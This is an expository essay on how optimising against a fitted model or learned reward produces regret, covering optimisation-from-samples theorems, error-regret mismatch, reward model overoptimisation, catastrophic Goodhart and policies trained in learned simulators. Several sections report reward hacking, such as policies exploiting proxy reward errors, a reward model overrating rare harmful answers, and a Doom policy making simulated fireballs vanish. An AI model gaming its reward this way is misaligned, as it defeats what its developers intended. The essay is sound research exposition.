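A limit on the model's largest error would be much more useful than a limit on its average error. Suppose the prediction is within ε of the true value at every input the search may choose. Let x* be the best available input and $\hat x$ the one with the highest prediction. Then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\bigl(\hat f(x^*)+\varepsilon\bigr)-\bigl(\hat f(\hat x)-\varepsilon\bigr)\;\le\;2\varepsilon,$$

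because $\hat f(\hat x)$ is at least as high as $\hat f(x^*)$. The regret is therefore at most 2ε, and the overestimate at most ε.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If two designs are worth 1.0 and 0.8 and the model predicts 0.9 for both, its error on each is only 0.1, but the search may return the worse design and lose 0.2.

The proof uses the model's errors at only two inputs. Regret is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best input plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. An engineer can measure the chosen input to find the overestimate, but she can't find the underestimate because she doesn't know which input is best.

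The largest error of the grower's model between doses of 0 and 1 is 1/6, so her regret in the narrow search is at most 1/3. In the wide search the largest error is 6.17, so the bound is 12.3, and her actual regret is 4. She can't calculate either bound from her test error.

### A machine with 10,000 switches

The problem may lie in fitting a model and then maximising it, and another method might find a good input from the same data. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) ask whether any method can find a good input from i.i.d. samples of a function's values. They allow the method unlimited computing time, but let the number of samples grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

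Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, describe a simple case where this is impossible. A machine has 10,000 switches and a running cost between 0 and 1. A hundred of the switches are good, but nobody knows which. If any good switch is off, the cost is 0.5 plus 0.00005 for every switch that is on. If all the good switches are on, the cost is only 0.00005 for every other switch that is on. The lowest cost is therefore 0, with the good switches on and all the others off.

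The owner has records of settings in which each switch was on or off at random. The chance that a given record has all 100 good switches on is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. Every record therefore fits the formula "0.5 plus 0.00005 per switch", and a model that uses it has a test error of zero. The model's lowest prediction, 0.5 with every switch off, is correct, but that setting costs 0.5 more than the best one. The model is wrong at the best input, which the search never reaches.

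The owner can't do much better with another method, because the records contain no information about which switches are good. But the machine is easy to optimise by experiment. With every switch on, its cost is 0.495. The owner can then turn off one switch at a time, turning each back on before trying the next. Turning off a good switch raises the cost to almost 1, and turning off any other switch lowers it slightly. After 10,001 trials, the owner knows all the good switches.

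This construction works only for some distributions, because one could also identify the good switches from records of settings with nearly every switch on. Balkanski and Singer therefore divide the switches into good, bad and masking ones. Good and bad switches behave alike when few are on, and a single masking switch hides the difference when many are on. For any distribution of records, some division hides which switches are good, because nearly every recorded setting with many switches on includes a masking switch.

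The cost functions in this construction are submodular, which means that adding an element to a set never increases the value by more than adding it to a subset of that set. They are also PAC learnable under every distribution. But no method that uses polynomially many samples is guaranteed to get closer to the minimum than 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as the number of switches grows. Tossing a coin to choose between everything off and everything on needs no data and comes within 1/2 of the minimum on average.

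### Coverage and convex functions

The original theorem concerns maximum coverage. An advertiser can rent k of n billboards and wants as many people as possible to see at least one of them. If the advertiser can find out how many people any set of billboards would reach, repeatedly adding the billboard that reaches the most new people gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum reach. Coverage functions are also learnable, meaning that with data from enough past campaigns, the advertiser can predict the reach of nearly all further campaigns of the same kind to within a small percentage.

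Balkanski and colleagues prove that past campaigns are still not enough to choose a good one. In their construction, the billboards form groups of k, plus some masking billboards. In one group the billboards reach mostly different people, while in the others they increasingly reach the same people. The data hide this difference because small campaigns include only a few billboards from any group, and in large campaigns the masking billboards already reach everyone. The advertiser may be able to identify the groups from the data, but not which group is the good one.

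| Problem | With measurements on demand | From polynomially many i.i.d. samples |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | At least 63% of the best value | No ratio better than $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$ |
| Submodular minimisation, values from 0 to 1 | The exact minimum | No guaranteed error below 1/2 − o(1) |
| Convex minimisation, values from 0 to 1 | Any desired precision | No guaranteed error below 1/2 − o(1) |

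Ω hides a constant factor, so the coverage ratio is at most $2^{-c\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some positive constant c. This bound falls towards zero as n grows, but more slowly than any negative power of n. It applies when the number of people is polynomial in n. Without this restriction, the ratio is at most about $n^{-1/5}$, which is 1/16 for a million billboards. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the coverage bound with √n in place of √log n, which would be a much stronger claim than the original theorem. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) gives the bound with √log n.

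*The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves that the number of samples needed for a non-trivial approximation to a convex function's minimum is in general exponential in the dimension, even when the function is PAC learnable. This is perhaps the most surprising of the results, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search can't get stuck at a worse one.

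### When samples are enough

These theorems show that every method fails on some functions in a class, but many other classes are easy. If a set's value is the sum of its elements' values, one can estimate each element's contribution by comparing the average value of samples with and without it, then choose the k elements with the highest estimates. This works when each element is included in a sample independently of the others, with a probability that is not close to 0 or 1.

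Balkanski and colleagues also prove that learning a monotone submodular function to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² at every input is enough to get about 63% of the best value. Such accuracy is not necessary, however. For example, if a set is worth as much as its best single element, samples can be enough to find a best set even when they don't determine the function's value everywhere.

Richer data can also help. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* shows that if the data record which people each past campaign reached, and not just how many, a search can achieve a constant share of the maximum reach for some sample distributions, but not all.

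Knowing the form of the objective can make the density ratio less of a problem. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) studies functions that are sums of terms, each involving only a few variables. Take f(x₁, x₂) = −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 2)², whose maximum is at (1, 2). The data may contain points with x₁ near 1 and others with x₂ near 2, but none near (1, 2). A model that learns the two terms separately can still find the maximum.

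The regret bound that Kuba and colleagues prove requires the data to cover the combinations of values within each small group of variables, but not every combination of all the variables. For a protein with ten variable positions and 20 possible amino acids at each, the density ratio can reach 20¹⁰, about 10¹³, if the training distribution is uniform. If the objective is a sum of terms that each involve two positions, the relevant ratio is at most 400. The bound assumes that the objective has this form, that the model class contains the true terms, and that correlations in the data don't make the terms' contributions indistinguishable. An engineer can check the correlations, but a low test error doesn't establish that the objective has no other terms.

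### The error-regret mismatch

Developers train language models with learned rewards, which also have test errors. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as an answer to each prompt. Its regret here runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call it an "error-regret mismatch" when a learned reward has a low average error but leads to a policy with a large regret.

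Their definition of safety fixes an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L. A training distribution is safe if, for *every* reward model with an average error of at most ε under it, all policies that maximise the learned reward have regret below L. The error is measured relative to the range of the true reward. A single low-error model that fails this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

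Two of their results look contradictory until one notices the order in which the quantities are fixed:

- For every L above 0 and every distribution that gives each state and action some probability, there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe.
- For every fixed ε and L, a distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only states and actions whose total probability is below ε.

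Suppose a prompt has one good answer, worth 1, and 200 bad answers, worth 0. The rarest answer is a bad one that makes up 0.1% of the training distribution. A reward model predicts 1.01 for this answer and is right about all the others. Its average error on that distribution is 0.00101, but the policy that maximises the predicted reward always gives this bad answer and has a regret of 1.

For this distribution, an average error below 0.001 would rule out the failure. A bad answer can win only if the model's errors on it and on the good answer add up to at least 1, and this adds at least 0.001 to the average even if all the error is on the rarest answer. But if the developer has fixed the tolerance at 1%, no training distribution is safe. At least one of the 200 bad answers must have a probability of 0.5% or less, and a reward model could overrate that answer and still be within the tolerance.

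In general, Fluri and colleagues prove that a distribution D is safe if

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot\min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where γ is the discount rate for later rewards, range J is the difference in total reward between the best and the worst policy, and range R is the range of the reward for a single action. This threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The trouble is the minimum of D, the probability of the rarest combination of state and action. With 10,000 possible words there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, so some have a probability of at most 10⁻⁸⁰. No test set could confirm an error that small.

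In a LessWrong forum post summarizing the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be very rare in the reward model's training data. The reward model could overrate one of these rare styles with almost no effect on its average error.

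### What a penalty changes

Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model before this stage of training. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, the best policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(predicted reward/λ).

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer worth 1 in 99.9% of cases and a bad answer worth 0 in 0.1%, and λ is 0.5. Without the penalty, a predicted reward of 1.01 for the bad answer is enough for the policy to choose it. With the penalty, the predicted reward must be about 5.55 for the policy to give the bad answer 90% of the time. This raises the average error to about 0.0056, which is still below 1%. If the reference policy gave the bad answer once in a million times, the predicted reward would have to be 9 for the policy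 to give it that often, but the average error would be only 0.000009.

Fluri and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For any fixed penalty, a distribution is unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to everything that some worst-possible policy does. They prove separately that, in the usual training from human comparisons with a KL penalty, the training distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a low enough probability to at least one bad answer.

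When training includes a penalty, a small enough average error guarantees that the trained policy is better than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the true reward with the penalty. How small the error must be depends on the distribution, as it does without a penalty.

A cap on the predicted reward would prevent the failure in the example. If the reward model could never predict more than 1, the penalised policy would give the bad answer no more than 0.1% of the time. But the cap doesn't help when the good answer is as rare as the bad one, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy adopt the good answer also lets it adopt a bad answer with the same predicted reward.

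### Accuracy along the search's own path

A search evaluates only some inputs, so it doesn't need a model that is accurate everywhere. Qian and colleagues call a class of functions algorithm-dependent learnable if, with high probability, the fitted model is accurate at every input that a given algorithm evaluates when it runs on that model. For algorithms that compare values, accurate means that each prediction is within a factor of 1 ± β of the true value.

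They prove that this is enough for greedy selection, which adds the best billboard at each step. Choosing 10 of 1,000 billboards this way takes 9,955 predictions, because the path includes the candidates the algorithm rejected. That is still a tiny fraction of the space, which has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the error grows. For ten items and a monotone submodular objective, the formula in the theorem gives these shares of the best possible value:

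| Error β along the path | Guaranteed share, 10 items | Guaranteed share, 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% or less |

A longer search needs more accurate predictions because each new item adds only a small part of the total. An error of 1% of the total can be as large as the amount the hundredth item adds.

A search that follows gradients uses the model's slopes rather than its values. An error of 0.01 × sin(1,000x) never changes a prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. A model that overestimates every value by exactly 100 still has the right slopes everywhere, so the search ends up where it would have with the true function. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) likewise concludes that a gradient search works better with a model that matches the true gradients.

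Qian and colleagues prove a guarantee for minimising a convex function by gradient descent. If the model's gradient is within ζ of the true gradient at every step, and no two allowed inputs are more than D apart, the result is at most ζD above the minimum, plus an amount that shrinks as the number of steps grows. The same holds for maximising a concave function, like the grower's. Her line has the correct slope of 1 at a dose of 0.5, but her search continues to a dose of 3, where the true slope is −4. The slope error ζ is then 5 and the range D is 3, so the guarantee allows a regret of 15.

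Nobody can check the condition from the existing data alone. An engineer can run the search on a computer and list the inputs it visits, but she would have to measure those inputs to know whether the predictions are right. Qian and colleagues accept this. They also propose a practical method that builds plausible improvement paths from the existing data and trains a model on them, but they call its link to their theorems "motivational rather than a formal implication". On five tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark of design problems such as robot shapes and DNA sequences, the method had the best average rank of the 25 methods compared, at 3.1. That is some evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that the condition held.

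### Ranking instead of predicting

Adding 100 to every prediction doesn't change which input is chosen, so a model may not need to predict values at all. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* that it needs to rank the best inputs above the rest. They define the ranking error as the probability that the model fails to rank a random near-optimal input above a random input that isn't near-optimal.

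They derive one upper bound on this error for models trained to rank pairs of inputs and another for models trained to predict values. The bound for ranking consists of the error on the training pairs, terms for the model's complexity and the sample size, and a term for how much the training pairs differ from pairs of one near-optimal and one other input. The bound for prediction multiplies the mean squared error and similar complexity terms by 8/γ², where γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal input and any other. If γ is 0.1, the factor is 800, so a mean squared error of 0.001 is enough for the bound to allow a ranking error of 80%.

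Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking is provably better when γ is small and the ranking model has a low training error and a moderate mismatch. But they compare upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't imply a lower error. The bound for prediction has no mismatch term only because its proof treats the training data as an equal mixture of near-optimal and other inputs, whereas the data may contain no near-optimal inputs. For a continuous objective, some inputs lie just inside the near-optimal set and others just outside it, so γ is normally zero and the bound for prediction places no useful limit on the error.

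Their experiments give more direct support. On Branin, a test function of two variables with three equally good optima, they trained models on the worst 60% of the points. A model trained to rank the top fifth of those points above the others recovered all three peaks, while a model trained on squared error learned too flat a surface and missed the high-scoring regions. On Design-Bench, their method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven recent methods, and the runner-up, at 2.6, also learns rankings. Each task is scored by the best of 128 proposed designs, so a method can do well even if most of its proposals fail.

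The mismatch term depends on where the near-optimal inputs are, which the engineer is trying to find out. Under a smoothness assumption, Lyu and colleagues bound this term by an expression that grows with the distance between those inputs and the data. The ranking error in the Branin experiment also rose as they included inputs further from the data.

A low ranking error doesn't guarantee a good choice either, because it is an average. If a model ranks a million designs perfectly except that it puts one worthless design at the top, its ranking error is about one in a million, but a search that finds the model's highest-scoring design returns the worthless one. A ranking model also has no fixed scale, so its score doesn't predict how much the chosen design will be worth.

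### Are the worst cases realistic?

A fair objection is that real machines don't have a hundred switches that do nothing until all of them are on, and that training doesn't deliberately produce the most harmful reward model consistent with a low error. Lukas Fluri makes this point about the error-regret results, noting that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests and that how far worst cases explain failures in practice is still an open question. The fluorescent proteins are an encouraging example, since adding up the effects of single mutations explained most of the variance in brightness.

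The objection is stronger against taking the worst case over all models with a given test error, which is pessimistic because nobody is choosing the model to cause harm. Taking the worst case over inputs is much less pessimistic, since a search does favour the inputs that the model overrates. For example, the classifiers that labelled static as digits were trained in the ordinary way, and a search was used only to find the images.

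Many users also don't need what the theorems rule out. They want a design better than those they have, even if it is far below the best possible. Qian and colleagues describe a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues on choosing from a random sample of candidates instead of the whole space. In that case, a class of functions can be optimised from samples exactly when it is learnable. The machine's hidden setting doesn't matter to an owner who only has to choose among random settings, because the sample will not include it.

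But a user can't tell from a low test error whether their own problem is one of the easy ones. Suppose one machine has the hundred good switches and another costs 0.5 plus 0.00005 per switch. The same model has a test error of zero on both. The chance that a million random test settings would reveal the difference is less than one in 10²⁴. Someone who believes they have the second machine must have a reason other than the test error, such as knowing how it was built.

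A model can also be accurate on average and still lead to high regret in problems that were not designed to make a method fail. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) took models that predict well on ordinary tables of data and tested them on 40 synthetic problems, allowing 32 extra measurements in each. Two rules for choosing inputs with potentially high values reduced the study's measure of maximum regret by 0.42 and 0.41 on average. Measuring random inputs reduced it by 0.05, and a rule based on the model's overall uncertainty reduced it by 0.06. The study concludes that improving the average prediction does not remove the false maxima that a search exploits.

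## How the gap grows with the strength of the search

Test error is a good guide when a search only slightly favours inputs with high predictions, but a poor one when the search always returns the input with the highest prediction. Most searches fall in between, so researchers measure how strong a search is and track the predicted and true values as it gets stronger.

The usual measure of strength is KL divergence. Write P₀ for the starting distribution, meaning the inputs that would come up without the search, and Q for the distribution of inputs that the search returns. The divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the returned inputs:

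$$K = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

K is zero if the search changes nothing, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A search that keeps only the top-scoring 1% of inputs makes each of them 100 times as likely, so K = log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Keeping only the top tenth of those adds another 2.3 nats.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to search with a language model. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, a fitted model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. If u is the share of possible answers with a lower score, the density ratio is n × u^(n−1), as it was for the best of a batch of compounds. The average of log u over the returned answers is −1/n, so

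$$K = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For large n it is close to log n − 1, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers.

The formula is exact only when ties are impossible. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is an upper bound in general. For example, if a language model has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives each half the time, the best of 1,000 samples is almost always the higher-scoring answer. That search has a strength of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

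### The most a search can gain

K limits how much any search can improve on the starting distribution. The derivation uses a general inequality. For any function f of the input,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[e^{f}\right].$$

To prove the inequality, we reweight P₀ by e^f. The KL divergence of Q from this reweighted distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, and a KL divergence can't be negative.

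Now suppose that the true values R under P₀ are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Set f = t(R − μ) for some positive t. The last term is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R]-\mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Even someone who knew every true value could not gain more than this from a search of strength K. Best-of-n sampling comes close to the limit when the scores themselves are normal with a standard deviation of 1:

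| n | Strength K (nats) | Largest possible gain in score, √(2K) | Average gain in score from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The same limit applies to the fitted model's errors. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and normal, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1. At K = 4 nats, a search can raise the average prediction by at most 4, half of it true value and half overestimate. A stronger search widens the gap in proportion to √K, but it also keeps raising the true value. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, can't by itself explain a search that makes the result worse.

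### Reward models and the first measurements

A reward model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Its developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record their choices, and fit a scoring function that tends to give the preferred answers higher scores. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance is 73%.

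Measuring how people rate the answers at every strength of search would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, stood in for the true objective and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held out 10% of these pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then searched for answers with high proxy scores and scored those answers with the gold model.

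They tried two kinds of search. One was best-of-n sampling. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights so that answers with high proxy scores become more common. With both, the proxy score kept rising as the search got stronger, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for √K, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

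$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With a larger β, the gold score starts to fall sooner.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's K. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about n = 1,400, and the gain returns to zero at 25 nats. Reaching 25 nats by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's K.

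Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very weak searches, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They found both formulas by trying out shapes that fitted the data, and neither has a derivation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the search returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it returned an answer about tornadoes and flying debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score dropped to −0.34. Scores for single prompts like this one are much more erratic than the averages.

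Better proxies withstood stronger searches. The constant β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, and more data also helped. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss do equally well under best-of-1,000, whatever mix of model size and training data produced that loss. So a test score can help a developer choose between proxies of the same kind. But it doesn't show how strong a search can be before the chosen proxy becomes unreliable. The researchers learned that by consulting the gold model.

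A larger language model did not make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were already better, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same K.

### Comparing one kind of search with another

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods partly because it counts every change in the answers, including changes that don't affect the score. Suppose a language model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" before training and all of them after. This alone adds at least log 100, or 4.6 nats, as much as choosing the best of 270 answers, even if the proxy and gold scores don't change.

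The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold score at first, but reached a higher peak gold score. K is therefore useful for tracking one method as it gets stronger, but much less useful for deciding which of two methods is safer.

Independent normal noise could have slowed the rise in gold score but not reversed it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may reward length without limit, and a strong search will produce answers that are much too long.

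### How much stronger a search more data allows

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the best achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The limit from K is the one derived above. The limit from M comes from a simple model in which every possible answer has its own independent, normally distributed true value.

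In this model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected true value stays at μ. Only a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, which leaves about 2pM compared answers to choose from. The best of N normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a careful version of this argument gives

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

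Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large. Someone who makes these comparisons learns the complete order of the answers and can pick the best suitable one.

The slow growth comes from the logarithm. Ten times as much data raises log M by 2.3, so it supports a search that is only 2.3 nats stronger, or about ten times as many answers per prompt in best-of-n sampling. The gain grows even more slowly, with √(log M). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

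A search much stronger than log M has to rely on differences in score that the data don't support. In the simple model, the true value would still level off without falling if the proxy score were each answer's expected true value given the data, as with correct shrinkage. The decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that their proxy scores were not expected values of this kind.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy at any n.

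For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) formula also fit well when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n sampling with a search that multiplied each answer's relative probability by e^(b × proxy score) for some positive b. Across all the settings, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variance.

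This is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root, because log M and √(log M) have almost the same shape over this range of M. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). Tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels were noise-free.

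There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers increased M from 2 to 1,000 by adding prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. They also used the gold scores to find the best n for each proxy, so the curve shows the gain from stopping the search at exactly the right strength. A developer without a gold model can only guess that strength.

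### When errors have heavy tails

All these limits depend on normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when extreme values are more common. They write the learned reward as the true value plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

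Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such errors once in 100 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average error by about 15 with a search of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers raises the average by the same amount with a search of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a search of 0.0003 nats could raise their average by at most about 0.02.

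Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an enormous predicted reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and practically the same true value. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training will necessarily find such a policy, since many others also score well.

The tails matter just as much for a search that keeps only answers with a score above some threshold. Suppose the true values are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of them. If the errors follow the same distribution, answers that score above 10 have an average true value of about 5, and answers that score above 100 average about 50. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, the averages are about 0.3 and 0.03, because a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error. A stricter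 threshold then selects almost entirely for larger errors.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary answers looked roughly normally distributed, and a direct search for high-scoring strings of text found no extreme scores. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The researchers could search only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, but their results suggest that these reward models have light-tailed errors.

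Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value keeps rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of it, provided there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be. But the gold scores in the 2022 experiment fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of the true value.

An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. The true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every true value, so the proxy is unbiased.

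| Search keeps answers that score above | Strength K (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.32 |

As the search gets stronger, the true value of the chosen answer first rises, because the search removes the bad answers. It then falls, because only the mediocre answers have errors large enough to reach the highest scores, so the search picks them over the good ones. This is the same rise and fall as in the experiment, and it happens without any heavy tails.

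### The gold model is a model too

The experiments with gold models show how one model's scores change when a search maximises another model's scores. Human judgement might behave differently, and it's hard to say in which direction.

Gao and colleagues warn that their set-up may not carry over to real settings because reward models resemble one another. Their gold model and proxies had the same architecture, so the gold model may also give too high a score to an answer that the proxy overrates. The measured decline would then be smaller than the true one. The design also leaves out differences between the labels and what people want, as when an evaluator prefers an answer that only looks correct.

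But a strong search also finds answers unlike the gold model's own training data, so some of the measured decline may come from errors in the gold model's scores. Its scores for the riddle about the holes are open to dispute. With n = 30,000, the search returned an answer about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, Llama and Qwen, so shared errors are less of a worry. They still name human preferences and actually training a policy as things to test. In practice, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, training runs commonly look healthy because the learned reward keeps climbing, while other evaluations of the language model peak and then decline. The rise and fall therefore seems real, but a developer would have no good reason to use the fitted constants to decide how far to optimise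 for human approval.

### Policies trained inside learned simulators

Games allow a cleaner test because anyone can measure the true score by playing the real game. A learned simulator, often called a world model, predicts what happens next from the current situation and the player's action. Developers can train a policy, or way of playing, entirely inside the simulator and then try it in the real game. Here the simulator is the fitted model, and the search chooses the policy.

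Such a search can be very strong, because small changes add up over many steps. If training shifts the policy's choices by 0.01 nats per step, the total over 1,400 steps is 14 nats, the same shift as choosing the best of about 3 million attempts. The simulator's errors grow at the same time, and *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so early mistakes compound. The policy also drifts away from the behaviour in the training data as it improves.

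In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained policies to dodge fireballs in a simulated version of the video game Doom. The simulator had learned from 10,000 games played at random. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, a policy discovered movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish in mid-air, which is impossible in the real game. The researchers then varied the simulator's "temperature", which controls how random its predictions are.

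| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, though, the monsters in the simulator never shot, so almost any policy would have scored well, and this isn't really a case of exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are the better example, because the policy had to find the simulator's mistake.

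Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy in a simulator of a battle game with ten heroes and tested it in 60 real games after every update. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No quantity that Kieto measured inside the simulator gave a clear warning of these collapses. During one of them, real wins had a correlation of only 0.23 with simulated reward, but 0.84 with real kills. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the simulator exaggerated the rewards of playing safe and training also penalised deaths.

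The simulator predicted the right number of falling towers on its training data. On 100 new games played by the project's final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as fell. After Kieto retrained it on the policy's recent games, the ratio dropped to 1.16. These results come from one game with one fixed opponent, but the true objective was the game itself, so no gold model could have distorted them.

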